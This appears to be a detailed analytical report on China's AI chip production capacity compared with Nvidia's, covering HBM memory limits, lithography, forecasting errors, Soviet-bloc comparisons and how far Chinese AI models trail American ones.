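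Chip counts also make Huawei's progress look better than it was. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's output to 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at about 3.8% of Nvidia's. McGuire had forecast 4% for 2026 in the high case. Huawei would have had to make about 3.9 million chips, in the same mix, to reach 10%. Nvidia would therefore still be far ahead if the count were off by a factor of two, but an error of that size would matter much more to someone estimating how many large models Chinese companies can train.

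### Why outsiders undercounted

Stockpiles explain much of the error for 2025. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China, enough for about 860,000 910C chips, which is more than Huawei's output in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at Chinese memory factories would have predicted almost no finished chips.

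The calculation has to include both new supply and old stock, for every part:

finished chips = the smallest result, across all parts, of (new supply + stock used) ÷ number needed per chip

New supply includes legal imports and smuggled parts. The formula also helps forecasters avoid the opposite error. Stock can raise output for a year or two without any improvement in domestic factories, so a forecaster who sees only finished chips may mistake the use of stockpiles for catch-up. Soviet bloc forecasts were less prone to this error because the bloc obtained many foreign parts only in small quantities.

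Motives may also have influenced the forecasts. The Commerce Department enforces the export controls, and a low estimate of Chinese output suggested that the controls were working. SemiAnalysis was calling for tighter controls on HBM, and its forecast that output would fall in 2026 without foreign memory supported its argument. These motives don't prove that anyone biased an estimate, and SemiAnalysis's high figure for 2025 conflicted with claims that the controls had already succeeded.

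### Direction is easier to forecast than amount

The CIA and McGuire both predicted that the leader would pull further ahead, and both were more reliable about this than about quantities. The arithmetic of growth gives a reason. Suppose the leader's output grows by 50% a year and the follower's by 20%. After five years the ratio between them is 3.1 times what it was. Now suppose both estimates are off by 10 percentage points:

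| Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Change in the ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 20% | 3.1 times |
| 60% | 10% | 6.5 times |

The gap widens in every row, so the forecast direction holds despite the errors, but the forecast amount is unreliable because the largest result is more than four times the smallest. The direction is safe to forecast only when the two growth rates are far apart. If both sides grow at about 40%, a small error can reverse the forecast direction.

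The direction of change can also be hard to predict when it depends on a single shortage, as in SemiAnalysis's forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026.

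## How close is China to making frontier AI chips at scale?

The memory shortage that upset forecasts for 2026 still limits Chinese production of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 1.5 million from Huawei, the largest Chinese producer. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so their combined computing power would be about 25 times that of Huawei's. China now makes AI chips in volume with the help of foreign parts, but it is still far from parity.

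### What goes into Huawei's chips

The Ascend 950 replaced the 910C as Huawei's flagship in 2026. It comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
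| 950PR | Phone-type memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column splits Epoch AI's total of 880,000 by counting each 950 as half an H100, which leaves about 0.8 for each 910C. The 910C is older but scores higher because it contains more silicon. It also depends most on foreign parts, including TSMC's logic dies and South Korean memory. The 910C makes up less than 30% of Huawei's chips in 2026 but almost 40% of their computing power. Epoch AI expects the stockpile it relies on to run out this year, so Huawei will have to replace a large part of its output to keep the total from falling.

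How much of this counts as domestic depends on the definition. Chips with Chinese HBM provide about 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power, or about 2% if the 950PR is included. Epoch AI uses the narrower definition in projecting that Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia through 2028.

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's total for 2026 reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Other estimates are lower. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. The least certain input is smuggling, which Epoch AI inferred from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors. It calls the result highly speculative. About 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on it.

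Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI computing output. Including the other Chinese producers would bring the total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still under 5% of Nvidia's output. A fair comparison would then also have to include Nvidia's American competitors.

### Why memory is the limit now

Logic dies seem to be less scarce than HBM. Huawei's 1.07 million 950s need 2.14 million good dies, each about 400 square millimetres. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, SMIC would get 79 good dies from a wafer and need about 2,300 wafers a month. At 0.5, it would get 24 and need about 7,400.

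TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese column from July 2026, reports a target of 70,000 wafers a month for SMIC's 7 nm line by the end of the year. It also says the line can make only 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for 4.2 million. At the target volume, that is about three AI chips per wafer, which makes sense only if most of the wafers go to phone processors and other products. The column doesn't clearly source its figures, so they are weak evidence of a logic shortage. Even a tenth of the stated capacity would nearly cover Huawei's needs in the worse case.

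HBM is harder. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats these as rates reached at the end of each year and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so most of the 2026 expansion adds to output in 2027. Together, these two assumptions cut the estimate of 2026 chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters, so the estimate could be much too low if CXMT expands early.

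In late October, CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, the type of HBM used on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, within two months. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that only 20–30% of CXMT's output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Hess (2026) links the decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on equipment in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. A month later, Downing (2026) reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

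The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need almost a million good HBM stacks, four for each chip. CXMT could have supplied some stacks of an older type, and Huawei ships memory of its own design without naming the manufacturer. Still, the estimate for 2026 now looks too high. Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to 70% would increase its output of good stacks as much as using 2.8 times as many wafers.

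### Why chip performance matters more by 2028

Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

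The gap in memory supply shrinks as CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, expand and improve their yields. The gap in chip performance grows because Nvidia will be selling newer chips that do far more arithmetic with each gigabyte. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are a fair way to compare their contributions. Measured this way, memory supply accounts for about 80% of the total gap in 2026 and just over half in 2028, when chip performance matters about as much. More HBM would still raise Huawei's output in 2028, but each extra gigabyte would add only a ninth as much computing power as it would for Nvidia.

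Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and logic could become the bottleneck. Denser circuits won't help much either, because SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. TSMC's best process will stay about twice as dense as SMIC's.

The ninefold lead per gigabyte is uncertain because it depends on Rubin Ultra, an Nvidia chip planned for 2028. Epoch AI assumes the chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If it had twice the assumed memory and the same speed, Nvidia could make only half as many chips from the same supply of HBM, and its lead per gigabyte would fall to roughly 4.5 times. Epoch AI's confidence intervals still leave a total gap of more than 20 times.

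The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data. It falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. Bandwidth is often the better measure for chips that generate a model's answers, because they have to read the model's stored values repeatedly. At an assumed price of about $20,000, Huawei's 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar, though the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), so it may now be worse value.

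### Ways round the limits

Huawei's smaller logic dies are the simplest workaround. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45% of the 950's, so a wafer of 950 dies would yield about 1.7 times as much working silicon. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, it would yield almost four times as much as a wafer of 910C dies. But the 950 is a weaker chip because it has 40% less logic area than the 910C, and Huawei uses some of that area for circuits that make the 950 easier to program for people used to Nvidia's chips.

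Phone-type memory eases the shortage of HBM but is slower. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. If a chip has to read 100 gigabytes for every word it writes, the 950PR can write at most 16 words a second and the 950DT 40. The slower memory severely limits how fast the chip writes answers but has little effect on how fast it reads prompts.

A third approach is to connect many weak chips so they work like one large machine. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, while Huawei's equivalent, the CloudMatrix, links 384. Huawei says more than 1,000 of its 910C systems are in use (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has 8,192 chips, which in theory can do as much arithmetic as about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s.

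In Nvidia's system, every chip can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024. Data travelling between distant chips shares slower, busier routes. This arrangement suits models made of many specialised parts, because each chip can hold a few parts and exchange short messages with the rest. It works badly if the software keeps sending large amounts of data across the whole system. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the network handles this.

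More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a system of 8,192 chips has a failure about every five hours, compared with every day and a half for a system of 1,200. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with large systems. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that better packaging, networks and software are already narrowing the effective gap.

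Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one logic die on top of another, a design it calls LogicFolding. The dies connect through tiny copper pads joined directly together, which is known as hybrid bonding. Engineers can then split a circuit between the two dies, so some signals travel a short vertical distance instead of through a long wire across one die. Huawei reports that its 2026 phone processor, which uses LogicFolding for part of the chip, has 54% more transistors in the same area. It also advertises 41% lower power use and a 13% higher clock speed, but the chip can't deliver both at once because they come from different settings.

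Large AI dies will be much harder to stack than phone dies. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone die would have a 12% yield on an 800-square-millimetre die. If a factory stacks untested dies in pairs, about half of the phone stacks work but only 1–2% of the large ones do. Testing the dies first avoids most of this penalty, though a failed bond still ruins two good dies. Heat is also a problem because a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip uses hundreds.

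Huawei therefore plans to practise on phones, which sell in the tens of millions, and to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip only in 2030. The plan has some practical support, since YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory and most of the bonding machines aren't subject to export controls. But Nvidia's Feynman chip should have stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process. It would fit over 500 million transistors above each square millimetre, while Huawei's unstacked chips would have about 137 million.

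### Can China make its own lithography machines?

Reuters (2025) reported in December that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had completed it early that year by reverse engineering the Dutch company's designs. The machine produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. According to Asia Times' account of the Reuters report, the government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

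Those dates are for a demonstration. ASML took nearly two decades to perfect its EUV machines before chipmakers used them commercially in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. The Chinese team has the advantage of knowing the design works, and several members have built an EUV machine before. If they need half as long as ASML, counting from the prototype, commercial production would start around 2034. The mirrors may be the hardest part to copy. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that China has struggled to match the optics that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

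In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source. It claimed that 90% of the parts were Chinese and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the prototype produces 15 watts. The light sources in ASML's production machines produce 250 watts or more. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, so at 15 watts a machine would run at a small fraction of commercial speed.

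Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that the publicity about EUV progress was partly meant to persuade Western governments that their export controls were pointless. Another professor pointed out that state-funded researchers need to show results. East Germany's leaders had similar motives when they celebrated the megabit chip.

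China is further along with immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has started to produce its own, moving beyond prototypes toward limited commercial use. China makes about five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

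Five machines could still matter for AI chips, which need relatively few wafers. If each machine makes 250 exposures an hour and runs 80% of the time, and each wafer needs 50 exposures, five machines could process about 14,000 wafers a month. That is more than Huawei needs for its 950s, even with a poor yield. The first Chinese machines are probably slower and less accurate than this, and SMIC is still testing one.

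China's lithography machines also aren't fully Chinese. The leading model uses Zeiss lenses, according to a Financial Times investigation based on unnamed sources and relayed in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. How the lenses reached China is unclear, so a forecaster can't assume that more will follow. The investigation also found that Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and getting chip factories to try their machines. A Bernstein analyst compared Huawei's role to a project manager's.

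SMIC can also print finer features with its existing DUV machines by splitting each layer across more exposures. Huawei has applied for patents on a four-step version, but it is unclear whether this unusual route can reach the frontier, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about 5 nm until at least the end of the decade.

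### Signs of faster progress

Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960 chip, which its 2025 roadmap scheduled for the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 the company split the chip into two versions, one due in the first quarter of 2027 and the other in the third, according to Lockwood, who tracks the Ascend line. The second version, the 960PR, will process four-bit numbers twice as fast as expected, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. AI models can often use numbers this short with little loss of quality.

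The original roadmap called for a fourfold gain over two generations, and the new one calls for sevenfold. That would raise performance from the 950's 2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) to about 14 in 2028, slightly more than Nvidia's current B300. If the 960DT improves as much as the 960PR, Nvidia's expected ninefold lead per gigabyte in 2028 could fall by half. But some of the gain comes from designing the chip around short numbers, and that part won't help programs that need longer ones.

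In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) account for the new roadmap and still conclude that Huawei will "almost certainly not" catch up by 2030. They expect it to stay around four years behind in both chip performance and total computing power.

The 950PR is an early test of how reliable these roadmaps are. Huawei launched it in March 2026, in the quarter it had promised. But according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, the accelerator card built around it delivers 1.56 petaflops, 22% below the 2 petaflops on the roadmap. Huawei's launch dates may therefore be more reliable than its performance targets, though one chip is a small sample.

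A launch date is also a poor guide to production volume. Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, half the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

China's memory production could grow much faster than its logic production. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and it may devote more than 30% of that capacity to HBM, up from 9% in 2026. Together these changes would increase its HBM wafer output tenfold. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity as high as 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI tested a more optimistic 2 million, with 30% for HBM, and found that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The same calculation with 1.4 million wafers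 gives about 8 to 13 million.

The higher estimate would require Huawei's total output to roughly double every year from 2026. That output would still be less than Nvidia's 23 million in 2026, so Huawei would be more than four years behind. The calculation is very rough because it relies on guesses about a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. Smuggling could add to the total, but not enough to close the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it with in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

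Huawei's domestic competitors are growing too. TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves should take another 23%. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the foreign share will fall from 34% to 21%. These forecasts are good evidence that Chinese customers are switching to domestic chips, but weaker evidence of technical progress, because domestic suppliers also gain market share when the US or Chinese government blocks imports.

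### How China differs from the Soviet bloc

In 1983, Soviet factories made perhaps 0.1–1% as many microprocessors as the non-communist world. Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and SMIC also makes phone processors in large numbers. At these volumes, Chinese engineers can find and fix manufacturing faults much faster than Soviet engineers could. They can also try a new technique such as LogicFolding on a cheap product that people are already buying.

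Morgan Stanley estimates that Chinese demand for AI computing could reach 646 billion yuan a year by 2030, and the producers are commercial companies that can profit from a shortage. Huawei raised the price of its 950DT when it ran short, and CXMT's memory earns high prices for the same reason. Both companies therefore have the money and a motive to expand. Soviet plant managers had less reason to expand, because increasing output mostly earned them a higher quota. The Chinese state still owns large stakes in the memory makers and influences who gets scarce chips, but more than a dozen chip designers compete for SMIC's capacity and for customers such as ByteDance.

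Many Chinese firms also learned by serving foreign customers, who could have gone elsewhere. Companies such as JCET have packaged chips for the world market for decades, which is one reason Huawei's stacking plan is plausible. Huawei is looking for AI chip customers in Malaysia and Egypt. Robotron, by contrast, earned its best profits from socialist countries that had little choice of supplier.

China has also hired people who already know how to do the work. Former ASML engineers bring experience that Soviet agents couldn't get by stealing a design. Chinese chipmakers still buy foreign machines openly. China provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, although it can't buy EUV machines or some advanced DUV ones.

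These advantages address the Soviet bloc's worst problems, which were low volume, weak suppliers and captive customers, but they help less when nobody will sell China a part it needs. Chinese lithography companies need Zeiss lenses much as East Germany needed an American ion implanter, though China has far more money and engineers to develop a substitute.

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about half as many years as Soviet mainframes trailed IBM's, but the performance gap is no smaller because AI chips improve so quickly. On paper, the gap is already about sevenfold, compared with perhaps fivefold for the mainframes.

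## Can a country build frontier AI without frontier chips of its own?

The best Chinese AI models trail their American rivals by months, while Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years. A country can train models on chips it bought, rented or smuggled, and its researchers can learn from work published elsewhere. A forecast of when a country will catch up in chips is therefore a poor guide to when it will catch up in AI.

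### How far behind are Chinese models?

One way to measure the lag is to take a model's test score and find when a leading model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone can download "open-weight" models, which include many of China's best. On 3 December 2026 the top one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

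Most other measurements give a longer lag:

| Comparison | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general abilities, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general abilities, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models, general abilities, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests, 2026 | 8 months |
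| Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 months |

The second and third rows come from Epoch AI. The cybersecurity figure comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The government result, reported by The Decoder, comes from CAISI, the US centre that evaluates AI models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so private tests are probably the better guide.

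The gap has also grown recently. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index in September. Artificial Analysis then released a harder version with more private questions and more long, multi-step tasks for AI agents. According to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the best Chinese model trailed by 12 points on the new version, and the gap had grown to 18 by 8 December. The new test probably explains much of the rise to 12, but not the rise from 12 to 18. In a little over a month, the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one.

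### How large a lag should the compute gap produce?

About 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This sevenfold gap is much smaller than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output this year, mainly because China has imported so many chips. Gaps between companies can be larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. 虎嗅网 puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's.

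A gap in computing power can be converted into an expected lag. Frontier training grows about 4.2-fold a year, so if computing power were all that mattered, a follower with a gap of R would be able to train today's frontier model after

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(4.2)

Better methods shorten the wait, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Suppose that this requirement falls threefold a year and the follower learns every improvement at once. The 4.2 in the formula then becomes 4.2 × 3, or 12.6:

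| Gap in computing power | Expected lag, no better methods | Expected lag, methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 16 months | 9 months |
| 25 times | 27 months | 15 months |
| 36 times | 30 months | 17 months |

With shared methods, the sevenfold national gap implies a lag of nine months. That is close to the results of the private tests, so the small gap between models is less surprising. The 36-fold gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek implies a longer lag than any measured. But OpenAI has to serve far more users, so DeepSeek may be able to spend a larger share of its chips on training. If that share is three times as large, the effective gap falls to 12-fold and the expected lag to about a year. Something other than chip allocation must explain the remaining difference from the measured lags.

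Skill matters as well as chips. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may, however, have had less reason than Moonshot to release its best work.

### More efficient methods

Chinese developers have worked hard to get more from each chip. Their large models mostly consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which process any given word. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses only about 3% of them at a time.

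DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long documents. Normally, a model compares each new word with every earlier one. With sparse attention, it compares the new word only with the earlier words that a quick search picks out as most likely to matter. Hu, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TeleChat to Xing4*, simulated this on Huawei chips for China Telecom, using documents of about 256,000 tokens, or word pieces. The chips processed prompts 2.7 times as fast but generated answers only 1.2 times as fast. Reusing each search in several layers of the model raised the speedups to 4.7 times for prompts and 1.3 times for answers. Real systems would probably gain less, because the simulation left out some of the work of serving users.

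DeepSeek published its method, which let China Telecom use it and lets American companies use it too. A shared method lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability but doesn't change the ratio between the two sides. To narrow that ratio, Chinese developers would have to find better methods than their rivals and keep them secret, but most of them publish a great deal.

### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

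New export controls don't affect chips already in China, but those chips quickly become less useful for frontier training. If a frontier run needs 4.2 times as much computing power each year, a stock of chips big enough for one run today will provide only about a quarter of the computing power needed for one a year from now. Legal imports could refresh the stock, but Beijing has held back most of the H200s that Washington approved.

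Smuggling adds an uncertain number of chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At about $40,000 for an H200 and its share of a server, that would buy 75,000 chips, less than a tenth of Huawei's output in 2026, though other routes may carry more.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without breaking the rules on shipping them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says the November 2026 US rule on overseas data centres is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule's licence requirement starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

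Morrison Foerster explain that the rule covers some obvious workarounds. It counts data centres that pool their work over a network as one, and it applies even if a data centre's owner starts serving Chinese customers only after the chips arrive. Putting American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Another part makes it harder for foundries to treat chips from unapproved designers as uncontrolled, which might have stopped TSMC from making dies for Huawei.

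A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of 50 unconnected data centres. These 35,000 chips could run finished models or small experiments, but they couldn't easily train one large model, because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly. The rule therefore blocks large training runs more effectively than other uses. Its effect will also depend on how many licences Washington grants and how China responds. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the bureau filed the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

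### Learning from stronger models

In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power because the weaker model learns from worked examples, without the trial and error that produced the stronger model. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that American officials have accused Chinese AI developers of stealing intellectual property. 虎嗅网 lists American measures against distillation among the reasons Chinese models are falling behind.

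It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped. Open-weight models trail further on private tests than on public ones. This could be because distilled models should do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, or because developers trained their models on public test questions. Distillation also can't begin until the stronger model is available. As Raschka notes, American companies may reach a given score privately before they release a model, and the longer they wait, the longer a developer who relies on distillation has to wait.

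The routes differ in how far a denying state can close them:

| Route | Can a denying state close it? |
|---|---|
| Published methods | Hardly, and Chinese researchers develop many of their own |
| Chips already in China | No, but the stock loses value |
| New legal imports | Yes, by refusing licences |
| Smuggling | Partly, through inspections and controls on transit countries |
| Rented chips abroad | Largely for big training clusters, less for small ones |
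| Distillation | Partly, by blocking suspicious customers or delaying releases |

The last of these is expensive, because a company that holds back its best model also loses the income from it.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

If a denying state closed most of these routes, Chinese developers would have to rely on Chinese chips. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and in post-training it learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Developers don't always specify which chips they used for each stage:

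| Model | Parameters | Stage done on Chinese chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3 (China Telecom) | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | All | Ascend, number unclear |
| Xing 4, small version (China Telecom) | 29 billion | All | Ascend, number unclear |
| Xing 4, large version (China Telecom) | 285 billion | Pretraining | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion | All | Maker and number undisclosed |
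| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | A post-training run by outside researchers | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |

The TeleChat3 entry comes from *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Hu and colleagues detail the post-training methods for the large version of Xing 4, released as Xing4.1-Preview, but don't name the chips. According to Huawei's announcement, relayed by 第一财经 in *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), the whole model was trained on the 8,192 chips.

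Meituan's run was probably much larger. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says the full training run used "AI ASIC superpods", large linked systems of specialised AI chips. The Decoder reports that the run used more than 50,000 chips. But xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces that figure to Chinese media reports and guesswork, and says outsiders identified the chips as 910Cs from technical clues.

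LongCat-2.0 was competitive with American models available in mid-2026. In Meituan's comparison, it solved 59.5% of a set of hard programming problems, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but far fewer than Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 69.2%. *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云鹏, 2026) reports that Xing4.1-Preview came third for coding and joint third for agents in a Chinese ranking. China has therefore shown that it can train large, useful models without Nvidia chips.

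Huawei's 910C chip depends on foreign dies and memory, so models trained on it are good evidence about Chinese engineering and software but weaker evidence about what Chinese factories can produce. To train such models without foreign parts, developers would need newer chips with Chinese memory, which is still scarce.

### What makes Huawei's chips hard to use

DeepSeek's experience shows how difficult switching to Huawei's chips can be. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference. The city government of Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, says a group that includes Huawei has since post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's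 *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This work is a real advance, but post-training usually takes far less computing than pretraining.

云鹏 writes that many Chinese teams run models on domestic chips but very few pretrain large models on them. Leaving Nvidia's CUDA software means rewriting basic operations, getting thousands of chips to communicate reliably and sometimes redesigning the model. The TeleChat3 team also had to develop ways to check that calculations on Huawei's chips were accurate.

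Hu and colleagues describe the 910C as strong at multiplying large matrices but relatively weak at other arithmetic and at fetching data from memory. They therefore gave Xing 4 fewer, wider layers (45 instead of 60), which made training about 10% faster. They also stopped background programs from competing with training for the CPUs that direct the AI chips, which raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips and 5–10% on 8,192.

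Small delays matter more in a large system because every chip has to wait for the slowest. If each chip has a 0.01% chance of a delay in any training step, about 5% of steps will be delayed in a system with 512 chips and 56% in one with 8,192. Engineers who have only worked with small systems may never have seen some of these problems.

Meituan's figures suggest that LongCat-2.0 was expensive to train. A common estimate of the arithmetic in pretraining is

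operations = 6 × parameters in use × tokens

With 48 billion parameters in use and 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If it took two million, and each accelerator was a 910C with 80% of an H100's speed, this basic arithmetic would have used only about 7% of the chips' capacity, while large runs on Nvidia chips often use 30% or more. The true figure could be twice as high if Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator, and the formula leaves out the work of handling long documents. Even so, the calculation suggests that Huawei's chips lose much more of their rated speed in use than Nvidia's do. Meituan also reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, so the run was apparently stable.

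### Will computing power matter more from now on?

The routes described so far mostly help a follower train a model once. AI companies now also need computing power to run large numbers of agents, including agents that do AI research. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from under 1% to 26%. At OpenAI, agents do the equivalent of 5.7 days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day.

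When people did all the research, a company with excellent staff could partly make up for having few chips. AI agents weaken that advantage because the number a company can run depends on its computing power. A company with 36 times the computing power of a rival can run 36 times as many agents if both use equally efficient models and give agents the same share of their chips. Returns would diminish, because many agents would repeat each other's work or wait for the same experiments. If progress rises only with the 0.3 power of research effort, 36 times the effort makes progress about three times as fast, which would still be enough to widen a lag of a few months.

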